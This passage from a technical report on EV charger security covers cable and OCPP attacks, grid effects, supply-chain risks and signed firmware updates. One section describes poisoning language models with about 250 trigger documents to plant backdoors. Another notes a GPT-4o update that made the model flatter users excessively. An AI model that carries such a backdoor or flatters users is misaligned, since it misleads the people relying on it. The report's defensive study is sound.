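Switching off unencrypted sessions would prevent the downgrade, but it would also lock out older cars, many of which may be unable to update their charging software. Szakály and colleagues think the change could take a decade. In the meantime, they recommend that cars stop charging when the charger's figures disagree with the car's own sensors, that chargers raise the current gradually, and that both sides treat contradictory answers during set-up as a sign of attack.

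They also propose a way to send the key out of a radio attacker's reach. CCS cables contain a signal wire, inherited from slow charging, that carries a pulse 1,000 times a second and doesn't leak as radio. The charger could send a 128-bit key in less than 0.2 seconds by making each pulse slightly longer or shorter. The signal would still work as usual for older cars, and some existing equipment might need only a software update. The group reported the weaknesses to CharIN in November 2025 and withheld its attack software.

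The proposal assumes that a driver would notice any tampering with the cable itself. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Physical-Layer Signal Injection Attacks on EV Charging Ports*. They built a small radio-controlled device that fits inside a charging cable's connector. It manipulates the same kind of signal wire and the contact that detects whether the plug is in place.

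Charging standards represent states with simple electrical values, such as a fixed resistance for a connected plug, so anyone who reproduces a value can imitate that state. The researchers found 7 charging standards, used by 20 chargers, open to such attacks. A hidden device could interrupt charging, lock the plug into the car, or misstate the available current, and in some cases it could send false messages to the car's internal systems.

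An attacker has to plant a hidden device by hand in each connector, but the device remains after the attacker leaves. Shi and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed resistance with a component whose electrical response changes over time, which requires new connectors. They report that a prototype blocked their attacks. For chargers already in service, operators can have technicians look into the connectors on every visit and investigate any plug that repeatedly locks or fails while its neighbours work.

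### OCPP, the link to the platform

Beyond the charger, most messages use OCPP. The charger uses it to report its status, faults and meter readings and to check whether a card or account is valid. The operator's platform can use it to start or stop a session, limit the power, restart the charger, release a stuck plug or tell the charger to fetch new firmware. Anyone who can impersonate the platform can send the same commands.

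Bean and Manias (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure*, list TLS as optional in OCPP 1.6 and required from 2.0.1 onwards. The specification is slightly looser, because the lowest of its three security profiles uses a password without encryption and is meant only for networks that are already protected by other means.

| Version | Encryption | How the two sides prove their identity |
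|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Optional | An optional password for the charger; a later security supplement added the three profiles |
| 2.0.1 | TLS 1.2 or newer, except in the lowest profile | A certificate for the platform, and a password or certificate for the charger |
| 2.1 | As in 2.0.1 | As in 2.0.1 |

Bean and Manias point out that TLS 1.2 is weak in many configurations, so the version number alone doesn't show whether a connection is safe.

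The lowest security profile typically relies on a private mobile network, which didn't protect Flock's Condor cameras. An operator that uses TLS on every connection doesn't have to monitor its carrier for changes that could expose its traffic.

Version 1.6 is still in use because 2.0.1 uses different messages. To switch, an operator has to update its chargers and platform together or run both versions side by side. Some chargers will never receive the update because their manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Each charger also needs its own certificate, which has to be issued and renewed. While old chargers remain, the platform has to accept unencrypted connections, and an attacker could use one to pose as a newer charger. The platform can prevent this by recording the strongest security profile each charger has used and refusing anything weaker from that charger.

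### The German report and the industry's reply

In May 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published its first report on the security of public charging, covering 2025. According to heise online's *BSI on the risks of public charging stations*, the BSI considers OCPP's device authentication and session handling vulnerable and finds that companies implement the protocol inconsistently. Operators and manufacturers often adopt encryption and modern cryptography only partly, in some cases to stay compatible with older equipment. The BSI also sees significant vulnerabilities in operators' systems. It warns that an attacker who compromised one of the central certificate issuers could damage trust across the whole charging network.

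Some weaknesses concern billing. Bayern Innovativ's *BSI draws attention to cyber threats to charging infrastructure* (2026) lists charging cards that are easy to copy and fake payment codes stuck on chargers. It also describes Autocharge, a service that recognises a car by its network address. An attacker who imitates the address may be able to charge another car at the owner's expense.

The report is based on published research, which covers protocols in more detail than products. The BSI cautions that a system without publicly known flaws isn't necessarily safe, since manufacturers may not publish their findings. It wants binding technical standards and stricter testing.

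Kerstin Andreae of the BDEW, the German energy and water industry association, told heise online that there was no reason for alarmism. As far as the association knew, there had been no serious incident in the charging market that had to be reported to the BSI.

*Schnelllader im Visier von Hackern* (2026) reports a similar view from Adam Laurie, security chief of the manufacturer Alpitronic. He says successful attacks have so far taken place mainly in laboratories, but he sees targeted, coordinated probing of protocols such as OCPP in addition to the usual automated scans for known flaws.

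Andreae's statement is good evidence that nobody has shut down a large German charging network, because thousands of drivers would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against intruders who stayed hidden or small frauds that no company had to report. The 2022 attack on Russian motorway chargers did not need a sophisticated protocol flaw.

### One flaw in the platform, every device in the fleet

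If the platform accepts commands from unauthorized people, an attacker doesn't need to break the link between it and the charger. Drivers' apps also connect to the platform, and anyone can install one and study how it works.

Hetian Shi of Tsinghua University, who also led the study of charging connectors, demonstrated this at the security conference Black Hat Asia in 2026. According to Thubron's *Weak IoT security could make EV chargers vulnerable to mass shutdowns*, the audience chose Shanghai as the location. Shi found a free charger near People's Square in a Chinese charging company's app, took its identification number and disabled it remotely. Its icon in the app turned from green to grey. Shi disabled only one port, but he believes the same method could shut down a whole city's charging network. He found similar problems in 11 apps from European companies that rent out bicycles and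 scooters.

The demonstration built on a 2024 study in which Shi and others at Tsinghua examined 17 rentable devices and 92 apps. They found 57 vulnerabilities in 28 products, 24 of which could be attacked on a large scale. In a typical case, an attacker could guess an identification number, and the platform did not check whether the sender had any right to use it. The researchers also found authentication keys in firmware that many devices shared. The companies confirmed the findings and fixed most of the problems with the researchers' help.

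Identification numbers that are harder to guess would slow such an attack. If the example fleet's chargers had consecutive numbers, a program sending one request per second would reach all 5,000 in 83 minutes. But drivers can read a charger's number from a sticker or an app, as Shi did on stage, so it can't stay secret. The fix is for the platform to check every request against the customer's own session, so that drivers can stop only the charges they started. No customer's app account needs permission to disable a charger.

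Staff accounts need permission to control chargers, so an operator has to limit them in other ways. The platform could let each account change at most 50 chargers an hour, so that an attacker with one stolen password would need 100 hours to reach a fleet of 5,000. But an operator may need to stop every charger at once, for example after discovering a dangerous defect. Requiring a second person to approve fleet-wide commands on a separate device is a better safeguard than a delay.

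An attacker may also take the platform offline. Perry found flaws in two open-source platforms, and one flaw let an attacker disable the platform completely.

### How much a fleet can disturb the grid

Supply and demand on a power grid must match from second to second. The grid operators of continental Europe keep fast-acting reserves large enough to cover a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. This figure is a benchmark for the imbalance an attacker could cause by controlling the example operator's platform.

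A fleet of 5,000 chargers rated at 150 kilowatts each can draw at most 375 megawatts, half its combined rating, because each of its 1,250 sites has four chargers sharing a 300-kilowatt connection. At ten 25-minute sessions a day, each charger is busy about 17 percent of the time, so on average about 870 cars are charging and drawing a total of 130 megawatts. An attacker can stop those cars from charging or make them all start together, but can't draw power through a charger with no car connected.

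| Case | Power | Share of the 3,000 MW reserve |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 chargers at their rated power | 750 MW | 25% |
| The same chargers within their site connections | 375 MW | 12.5% |
| Average use | 130 MW | 4% |
| All public chargers in Germany, as counted by heise online | 8,500 MW | 283% |

The example operator's fleet therefore can't cause a continental blackout by switching off once. At average use, an attacker would need 23 such fleets, or about 115,000 fast chargers, to reach 3,000 megawatts, and Germany has about 50,000. If all 8,500 megawatts of German charging capacity were as busy as the example fleet, the load would be about 1,500 megawatts, half of the reserve. That estimate is crude, since cars often stay connected to slow chargers after their batteries are full. To switch off the whole load, an attacker would also need to control every operator's platform, or a component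 that they all use.

The comparison with the reserve leaves out the danger of repeated switching. Turning a load on and off in time with the grid's natural oscillations can do more harm than one change of the same size. In *PHANTOM*, Haider, Podder and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of such an attack with 200 megawatts of charging. They criticise it for assuming that the attacker knows the details of the generators and their controllers, and for connecting the whole load directly to the transmission grid, whereas real chargers are spread over local networks.

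The second danger is to the local grid, since a town's wires and transformers have much smaller margins than a continental grid. The BSI names an attack on the local network of a large charging site as one way to cause trouble.

Charging in both directions will increase these figures. If a car that draws 150 kilowatts can also feed back 150, switching from one to the other changes the grid's balance by 300 kilowatts. The example fleet's 130 megawatts would become 260 if every connected car could do this.

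Chargers can limit the effect of such attacks themselves. If each one waits a random time of up to ten minutes before it carries out a fleet-wide command, the 130-megawatt change happens at about 0.2 megawatts per second, which ordinary grid control can follow. Stops for safety reasons must stay immediate. The delay should be built into the charger's firmware and changeable only through signed updates, because an attacker who controls the platform could otherwise turn it off.

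### Misleading the load scheduler

An attacker can also falsify the data the scheduler uses instead of changing its commands. Suppose three cars at the example site are each drawing 100 kilowatts, which uses the full 300-kilowatt connection. If false readings put each car at 60 kilowatts, the scheduler calculates a total of 180 kilowatts and allocates the remaining 120 to a fourth car. The site then draws 420 kilowatts, 40 percent more than its connection allows, and the breaker trips. Testing the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scheduler worked correctly with the data it received.

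Haider and colleagues simulated a more ambitious attack. Their charging manager was a neural network trained to respect the laws of electricity, with identical copies in several separate charging systems. They trained attack software to choose which chargers to target and how to falsify their readings without setting off an alarm. On a grid with one transmission network and six local ones, the false data disrupted load sharing and caused voltage problems that spread from the local networks to the transmission network. They assumed the attacker could already alter the readings, and nobody has tried this on a real grid. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on plausibility checks, since false data can be physically plausible.

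A physical limit is harder to get around. The example site's separate controller should measure the total with its own sensor where the grid cable enters. This sensor would show 420 kilowatts while the scheduler still calculated 300, and the controller would then put the site in its safe state of 75 kilowatts per charger. If the controller read the same falsified meters as the scheduler, it would not detect the excess. The hardware limits inside each charger still protect its cable, whatever the schedule.

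These limits cap the power but don't stop an attacker from slowing down charging. An attacker who reports falsely high readings can make the site appear full, so that all four cars charge slowly unnecessarily. Comparing the scheduler's total with the independent sensor's reading would expose this. If the scheduler divides power according to what each car requests, an attacker on the cable can have a similar effect by inflating one car's request. The scheduler should therefore compare each car's requests with the power it actually takes and give any unused share to the other cars within a minute or so.

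Attackers can mislead drivers as well as software. *Remedying Cross-Domain EV Cyber Risk* (gHale, 2026) describes a Hong Kong Polytechnic University study of attacks on the navigation systems that recommend charging stations. By inserting a few well-chosen false prices and traffic figures, attackers could send many drivers to the same station at once and overload the local grid, without breaking into the power company's network. The researchers recommend better protection for the links that carry price and traffic data, and monitoring for unusual station recommendations.

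At the example site, such an attack would leave four cars sharing 300 kilowatts and the rest waiting. The risk is greater when several large stations share a local transformer, because grid companies often assume that their customers won't all reach maximum demand at once. A power limit at each site can't help if every site stays within its limit but their combined load is too high. In that case the grid company needs its own measurement at the transformer and a way to make the stations reduce their power over a connection that doesn't depend on any one operator's platform.

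## Compromise in the supply chain

A charger can also leave the factory with a flaw or hidden function already in its software. The manufacturer buys most of the parts, and its suppliers buy parts of their own, so the manufacturer has probably never examined much of the software it ships. Its digital signature doesn't help, because a manufacturer that doesn't know about a flaw or hidden function will sign it along with everything else.

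### From the parts to the pavement

The table covers the example charger's supply chain, from its components to the car park. In general, a compromise introduced early in the chain reaches more devices and is harder for the operator to detect.

| Step | What someone could insert | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and boards | An extra component, or a different chip from the one ordered | The manufacturer, by opening samples and comparing them with the design |
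| Radio modules | A second radio, or modem firmware with its own remote access | A laboratory that looks for unexpected transmissions |
| Charging controller | A service login left over from development, or an unintended flaw | The controller's maker, or outside researchers |
| Operating system | An altered or long-outdated copy | The manufacturer, if it builds the system from source itself |
| Software libraries | Malicious code in an update to a free component | Anyone who reads the code or sees odd behaviour |
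| Pre-trained models | Code hidden in the file, or a hidden trigger | A scanner may find the code, but probably nobody finds the trigger |
| Training data | Examples that teach the model a trigger | Whoever collected the data, while collecting it |
| Installation | A default password, or an extra box for remote access | The operator, by checking each unit against its factory record |

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library found in most Linux systems, was discovered largely by luck. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to the library. Someone had spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer before adding the backdoor. Freund caught it while it was mostly still in test versions of Linux. If he had not, kiosks and chargers could have received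 it in a routine update a few months later.

### One controller in many chargers

Most weaknesses in bought parts are accidental, but they spread in the same way as deliberate ones. Phoenix Contact, a German maker of industrial electronics, sells the CHARX SEC-3150, a controller that serves as the main computer in a modular kit for building chargers. The security company ivision examined one in late 2024 and found five flaws, three with severity scores of 7.8 or higher (*Exploiting the CHARX SEC-3150 Electric Vehicle Charge Controller*, 2025). An attacker with physical access, some hardware and about 12 hours could take complete control without a password.

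The controller had an internal message service that anyone connected to its local network port could use without logging in. One program that read these messages didn't check their length, so an overlong message could corrupt its memory. The program was there to meet Germany's calibration law for electricity meters and ran by default in German installations, so a charger maker could have acquired the flaw by complying with the law.

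ivision reported the flaws on 16 January 2025, and Phoenix Contact published its advisory on 8 July, almost six months later. The advisory concerns a controller, though, and an operator buys chargers. ivision doesn't say which models contain the part. An operator has to find that out from each manufacturer, and the manufacturer has to test the corrected firmware in its own product before the operator can install it. If those two steps took three months and two months, the last chargers would get the fix almost a year after the first report.

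The same local port connects several controllers at larger sites. ivision thought one of the flaws, which crashes the metering program for a few seconds, could probably disable all the chargers at a location, but didn't test this.

Nobody seems to have published a count of chargers by the parts they contain. The closest thing is a count by manufacturer from Löw, Eder and colleagues (2026) in *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity*, the German study of encryption on the charging cable. They combined official data with a map maintained by electric-car enthusiasts and identified the manufacturer of 40,949 fast-charging points in Germany. Alpitronic had built nearly 66 percent of them, or about 27,000, and ABB and Tesla had each built around 10 percent.

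Competition between operators does little to spread the risk, because four of the five largest buy more than 90 percent of their charging points from Alpitronic. The fifth, Tesla, builds its own. The four together have about 13,700 Alpitronic points, so a flaw in the company's software would affect all four fleets at once. At the example fleet's average of 26 kilowatts per charger, all 27,000 points would draw about 700 megawatts, a little under a quarter of the European reserve.

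None of this means that Alpitronic's chargers are worse than others. A company that builds two thirds of the chargers on the market can also fix them with one update. The supply of parts may be more concentrated than brand counts suggest, since every modem in the earlier survey of 325 chargers came from Qualcomm.

### Undocumented radios

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take apart equipment connected to the grid had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. According to one of Reuters' two unnamed sources, the experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many units were affected.

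The US Federal Highway Administration issued a security note that August, saying that undocumented cellular radios had been found in some foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. It again did not name a country or manufacturer. The agency pointed out that roadside signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and chargers use such parts. It advised road authorities to list their inverters, scan them for unexpected radio signals, remove any undocumented radios and separate the equipment from other networks.

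These accounts show that some equipment contained radios that its documents left out, but any claim about the radios' purpose is inference. A hidden radio could let someone get around a site's firewall, because it has its own connection to the outside. But a manufacturer might also put one board into several products and forget to document a part that only some of them use. Neither account describes a radio that sent data or received a command. The highway agency may also have relied on the same discoveries as Reuters' sources, in which case both accounts report one set of findings.

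Port cranes are a similar case. In *Sicherheitsrisiken durch chinesische Technologien und Investitionen in der kritischen Infrastruktur Deutschlands* (2026), its answer to a parliamentary question from the Greens, the German government recounted US suspicions about modems that everyday operation didn't need in cranes made by the Chinese state company ZPMC. It also cited a congressional report that ZPMC had pressed US ports to allow remote access to the cranes, and that many had agreed. ZPMC built 82 of the roughly 122 container cranes in Hamburg, Bremerhaven and Wilhelmshaven. Remote access that a customer grants openly may well be more useful to an attacker than a hidden modem.

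### The dispute over supplier countries

Those who want to exclude Chinese suppliers worry mainly about who controls the manufacturer. A manufacturer that can update its devices' firmware can change what they do, and a government that can give the manufacturer orders may be able to do the same. In the same answer, the German government pointed to Chinese laws that oblige companies and individuals to cooperate with the state. Writing about cars, it concluded that technical measures cannot rule out this kind of influence. It counted chargers among the connected energy equipment it was concerned about, and warned that coordinated access to many devices could affect the power supply even if each device is too small to count as critical.

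Chinese suppliers' market share adds to the concern. Despina Spanou, a senior cybersecurity official at the European Commission, put the share of high-risk suppliers in some critical sectors at 70 to 80 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EU Cyber Resilience Will Reshape Global Product Security Standards* (2026). The German government gave the same range for Chinese solar inverter makers in Europe.

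Opponents answer that a product's country of origin is not evidence of a flaw. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, objected that the EU's plans judged suppliers by country "rather than factual evidence and technical standards" (Free Malaysia Today, *EU's plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China's Huawei*, 2026). Huawei has an interest in the outcome, but others make the same point. Bork (2026), in *Cybersicherheit als Instrument der Handelspolitik*, argues that origin alone reveals little about how vulnerable hardware is, and that restrictions bring high costs and new dependencies. The German government wrote that nobody can rule out remote access or data leaks in home routers, whatever the manufacturer or country. It had no concrete evidence of either involving China.

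The cases in the preceding sections give some support to this view. Phoenix Contact is German and Flock Safety is American, so a ban on Chinese parts would not have prevented the flaws in either company's products. Open testing finds weaknesses regardless of who made the device. Under isolation, the charger can connect only to the operator's platform, which holds updates until the operator has tested and released them, so the supplier cannot connect to the charger directly.

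A test covers only the software installed that day, and the next update can change it. An operator can hold back updates, but it can rarely read the source code, so a well-hidden function would get through. A hidden radio would bypass network isolation altogether. The 2022 shutdown of Russian motorway chargers does not fully support either side of the debate over excluding suppliers. The supplier was in a hostile country, as supporters of exclusion fear, but withdrawing its remote access would have prevented the shutdown.

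For an operator of ordinary chargers, isolation and testing seem to be the better first expense because they also protect against careless domestic suppliers. Excluding a manufacturer makes more sense when it insists on keeping its own connection to equipment that controls a lot of power and the customer can't cut that connection.

Excluding Chinese equipment also costs money. Krone's *Wirbel um neue EU-Regeln für China-Wechselrichter* reports a Reuters estimate that the EU's restrictions on solar funding would affect at least 14 gigawatts of new capacity a year, over a fifth of installations. Inverters made in the EU cost 20 to 40 percent more than Chinese ones, which raises the price of a whole solar installation by about 2 percent. That 2 percent figure wouldn't apply to fast chargers, because power electronics make up a much larger share of a charger than inverters do of a solar farm.

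The EU has restricted funding for the equipment but has not banned it. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commission decided in April 2026 that clean-energy projects paid for with EU money may not buy solar inverters, or the equivalent equipment for storage batteries, from high-risk countries. The rule took effect for projects connected to the grid in November. It doesn't name chargers, but a charging site that adds a storage battery with EU money could fall under it.

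In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act covering 18 sectors, with powers to designate countries as a concern and force the removal of their suppliers' equipment. By May several member states doubted that the EU had the legal competence for this, because national security belongs to the states (Mondaq, *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*, 2026). According to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026), governments dropped the power to designate whole countries in early December. The EU could still exclude individual suppliers.

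Germany has decided less about Chinese-made components in its infrastructure than the public debate might suggest. In June its government had no overall picture of the critical ones, and a register begun in March will provide one only gradually. The government was also still examining whether existing law lets it prohibit critical components in the energy sector. By November the Interior Ministry was preparing tighter limits on Chinese equipment in 5G base stations, over the objections of the mobile networks (Mittelstand-Nachrichten's *Huawei-Verbot in deutschen 5G-Netzen*). Those limits would affect the networks many chargers connect through, but not the chargers themselves.

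The United States went furthest, and its telecommunications regulator now generally refuses to approve new inverters made in any foreign country, as Bork (2026) explains in *Wenn Herkunft und Stückliste über den US-Marktzugang entscheiden*.

### What can come with a model

Most manufacturers download and adapt speech or vision models trained by others, which introduces some risks that ordinary software doesn't have.

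The simplest compromise is a model file that runs code. Many models come in pickle, a Python format that stores data together with instructions for rebuilding it. The program that opens the file follows those instructions, so the file's author can make it do anything that program is allowed to do. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The site's scanner had not flagged them. Two months later, a newly disclosed flaw showed that attackers could bypass a supposedly safe loading option in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw. Newer formats that store only the model's numbers and their labels avoid the problem, and a manufacturer can convert an older file on an isolated computer.

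A backdoor is harder to find because it consists of ordinary weights. An attacker trains the model to behave normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a sticker. The parking camera on the example charger could recognise every badly parked car except those with a certain sticker on the bonnet.

An attacker may not need access to a model to plant a backdoor in it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words. The backdoored models wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. The backdoor didn't work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every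 model size.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it was no harder to poison. The 250 poisoned documents in its training data contained roughly 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent. This contradicts the natural assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to attack. Anyone who can get a few hundred pages into a public collection may be able to poison a model trained on it.

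However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one might need more documents. The experiment also did not include speech recognisers or cameras. The same mechanism should work on them, but the figure of 250 may not apply.

Ordinary testing won't catch such a backdoor. If the trigger is a four-word phrase from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are 625 trillion possible phrases (5,000^4), and a million test recordings would almost certainly miss the right one. Since the manufacturer can't rule out a trigger, it has to limit what the model can do when triggered, just as it does for adversarial inputs.

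The model can also change after purchase. If the assistant runs on a provider's server, the provider can replace the model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. No attacker was involved, but an operator's assistant built on such a service would have suddenly behaved differently.

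An operator can ask for a fixed, dated version of the model and repeat its own test, though neither measure would reveal a trigger. If the operator sends the same 200 questions every night and normally gets four wrong answers, chance alone would produce twelve or more on less than one night in a thousand, so a night with twelve is worth investigating.

### Bills of materials, signatures and build records

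When someone publishes a flaw in a part, the operator's first problem is to find out whether it owns that part. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the hardware, software, models and data in a product. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends extending it to configuration files and plug-ins, updating it with every change, and keeping a separate model bill of materials where possible. An entry for the example charger's speech model might look like this:

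| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Speech recogniser, version 3.2 | Find it in the fleet |
| Starting model | Public model, exact release and download date | Check for later warnings about that release |
| File fingerprint | SHA-256 hash, 64 characters | Confirm that this is the same file |
| File format | Numbers only, no code | Rule out code that runs on loading |
| Training data | Named public speech collection, plus 400 hours recorded in car parks | Trace data that turns out to be poisoned |
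| Runs on | Inference library, version 1.9 | Match flaws published in that library |
| Signed by | Charger manufacturer, with date | Establish who vouches for it |

An operator with a list of the whole charger's components could have searched it for "CHARX SEC-3150" on the day of Phoenix Contact's advisory and learned within minutes whether the charger contained that part.

The fingerprint is useful only if it came from the right source, so the organisation that trained the model should sign the fingerprint. A model often consists of many files, so the publisher computes a hash of each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The charger manufacturer checks the signature before using the files, and later signs its own adapted version for the device to check. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in April 2025.

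Build provenance records how the publisher made a file, which a signature on the file does not. The system that assembles the software signs a record of the source code, other inputs and steps it used. Provenance would have helped with XZ Utils, because part of the attack was in the published release packages but not in the public source code. Comparing the two would have exposed it.

The check is weaker for models. A training record can name the starting model and give hashes of the data, but repeating the training rarely produces exactly the same weights, so an outsider usually can't check the model by retraining it and comparing hashes. A poisoned model can have an accurate entry with a valid signature and a complete training record, which would include the 250 poisoned documents among millions of others.

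For a remote model, the bill of materials contains little more than the provider's name for the model. For everything else, its reliability depends on whoever wrote it. A supplier that left a radio out of the product documents would presumably leave it out of the bill of materials too, so somebody still has to open some chargers and check them against the list. Opening one charger is enough if the radio is in every unit, but if it is in one unit in a hundred, the manufacturer has to open about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

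## Remote updates of software and models

An operator that finds a flawed part in its 5,000 chargers will want to send the fix over the network, because visiting 1,250 sites takes months. Attackers want the same channel because it would let them take over the whole fleet or switch it off. According to *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, a firmware update is by definition remote code execution, so a device that accepts a party's updates also trusts that party to behave well.

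Attackers have already exploited software update channels. *Uptane* (Cappos, 2019) lists the malware NotPetya, which spread through updates, and Flame, whose makers impersonated Microsoft's Windows Update.

### One update, from build to confirmation

When the manufacturer of the example charger fixes a flaw in the program that reads messages from cars, it builds new firmware from source code. Malware on a developer's computer could add malicious code during the build. Keeping the signing key in a tamper-resistant module doesn't prevent this, because a compromised server can send the module the wrong file to sign. For large fleets, Moran and colleagues recommend preparing the update on a computer with no network connection.

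The manufacturer signs the update. It keeps an offline key on hardware that no networked computer can reach, and its staff fetch that key only to approve a release. It also uses online keys, stored on a server, to automatically sign routine statements, such as which version each charger should install. An online key is easier to steal, so it should never be enough to approve new software.

The signature covers a manifest, a small file that describes the update. The entries below follow Moran and colleagues, with values made up for the example charger.

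| Manifest entry | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 118 | Installing older firmware with a known flaw |
| Vendor and device class | This manufacturer, 150 kW model, board revision C | Installing genuine firmware made for another machine |
| Fingerprint of the file | SHA-256 hash | Installing an altered or substituted file |
| Size | 412 MB | An endless download |
| Storage location | Main computer, spare partition | Overwriting the wrong component |
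| Required earlier version | 117, if the file contains only the changes | Applying the changes to the wrong starting point |
| Expiry time | 30 days after signing | Passing off an outdated update as new |

The expiry time works only if the charger has a reliable clock. The last firmware for a discontinued product shouldn't have an expiry time, since nothing will replace it.

Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, specify that a device verifies the manifest's signature, then checks whether the update applies to it, and only then downloads the file. It then installs the file and verifies the result. A charger can do all this while it serves drivers if its storage has one partition for the running software and a spare for the new version. A power cut during installation then damages only the spare.

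When no car is connected, the charger restarts from the spare partition for a trial run, and a hardware timer starts at the same time. If the new software doesn't confirm within, say, 15 minutes that it works, the timer restarts the charger, and the bootloader goes back to the old partition.

The manufacturer should design the trial to check that the new software can read the meter, find the card reader and hold the site's power limit. The trial must also check that the software can reach the operator's platform, because an update that breaks the modem would pass the other tests and leave the charger unable to receive a correction. A mobile network outage would also cause this test to fail, so the charger should try again later before permanently rejecting the new version.

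A device can also keep a list of who may write to which component. The example manufacturer should use different signing keys for the separate power controller and the main software, so that someone who steals the main software's key can't remove the limits that protect drivers.

### What a thief can do with one key

If one key signs every update, an attacker who steals it can sign malicious updates that every device will accept. The Update Framework (TUF), begun in 2009 after its founders found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers, divides signing among four roles. The root role signs the list of keys that devices should trust. The targets role signs the list of approved files, the snapshot role signs a record of which versions of those lists are current, and the timestamp role regularly signs a short statement identifying the newest snapshot. Each role can require signatures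 from several keys.

Without the snapshot and timestamp roles, an attacker on the network could keep sending a device an outdated but genuine list to hide new fixes, or combine lists that were never published together. The Update Framework can't deliver an update over a blocked connection, but it lets the device detect that something is wrong.

Uptane, a related design for vehicles, uses two repositories. The image repository holds the approved software, and its most important keys stay offline. The director repository has online keys and chooses which version each vehicle installs. A vehicle accepts an update only if the information from both repositories matches. The Uptane standard mentions connected devices beyond vehicles as a possible use, and the split would suit charging stations well. If the manufacturer ran the image repository and the operator ran the director, the operator couldn't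 introduce its own software, and the manufacturer couldn't install any without the operator's instruction.

Uptane's deployment guide suggests requiring five of eight root keys and three of four keys for approving files. With those numbers, the theft of keys has these effects:

| What the thief has | What the thief can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The only key, in a simple scheme | Install anything on every device | Nothing |
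| The timestamp key | Hide new updates from devices whose connection the thief controls, until other lists expire | Approving any file |
| The director's online keys | Choose among genuine versions, including ones that don't work together | New software, and old versions that a counter blocks |
| One of four approval keys | Nothing alone | Everything that needs three signatures |
| One of eight root keys | Nothing alone | Changing the list of trusted keys |

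If each approval key has a one percent chance of being stolen in a year, a system that requires only one key has a one percent yearly risk of compromise. Requiring three of four keys lowers that risk to about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million, if the thefts are independent. They aren't independent when the keys are in the same safe, so Uptane advises storing each key separately. Extra online keys on one server add no protection, because a thief who breaks into the server gets them all.

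Recovering from a key theft takes longer than the theft itself. The holders of the root keys can revoke a stolen key and replace it, but Uptane still recommends inspecting affected vehicles by hand, since their software may no longer be trustworthy. If each technician can visit four charging sites a day, ten would need over six weeks to inspect the example fleet.

The third design, the manifest from the Internet Engineering Task Force's SUIT working group, is meant to be simple enough for very small processors. It was still a draft in June 2026. Its main contribution here is to let one manifest carry signatures from several parties, so a charger can require both the manufacturer's signature and the operator's approval. A thief who steals only the manufacturer's key still can't install anything. None of the three designs detects malicious code that both parties approve, as they might have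 approved the altered XZ Utils.

### Rollback protection and the Tesla Wall Connector

Old, flawed firmware still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone doesn't block it. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number in the device, which then rejects any software with a lower number.

In January 2025, the Tesla Wall Connector, a slow charger used in homes, hotels and car parks, had no protection against firmware downgrades. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Automotive, a team from the security company Synacktiv connected to the charger through its charging cable and installed an early, genuine firmware version that still contained debugging functions. They controlled the charger after about 18 minutes (Berard, 2025, *Exploiting the Tesla Wall connector from its charge port connector*). Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Wall Connector Firmware Downgrade Vulnerability* (2025)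 attributes the vulnerability to this missing protection and lists firmware 24.44.3 as the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8321* (2025) gives the severity as 6.8.

Tesla's fix gave each version a security number, and the updater rejected any version whose number was too low. The second part of Synacktiv's *Exploiting the Tesla Wall Connector from its charge port connector* describes how the team bypassed this check. The updater checked the number only once, when it approved a version, and the bootloader later checked the signature but not the number. A flaw in the order of the updater's steps let an old version replace the approved one before the restart. Tesla has since fixed this flaw too.

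In the second flaw, the check comes too early. Moran and colleagues warn that firmware can change between being checked and being used, and recommend verifying it again at start-up. Synacktiv likewise suggests comparing the numbers in the bootloader. But Tesla's updates don't replace the Wall Connector's bootloader, so a check there has to be in place before the charger leaves the factory.

The software that checks signatures can have flaws. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from Fuzzware.io demonstrated one in Tesla's Wall Connector that let them run their own code. That code stayed on the charger after a restart and blocked later updates, according to iTnews' *Researchers chain Tesla charger bug into a four-vendor EV worm* (2026). The attack then spread by radio to a car's entertainment system and from there to chargers of two other brands. The researchers used contest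 hardware and stressed that they hadn't shown it spreading among arbitrary cars or chargers. Tesla said it had patched the flaw late in 2025. A charger that already blocks updates can't be patched over the network, so someone has to fix it on site.

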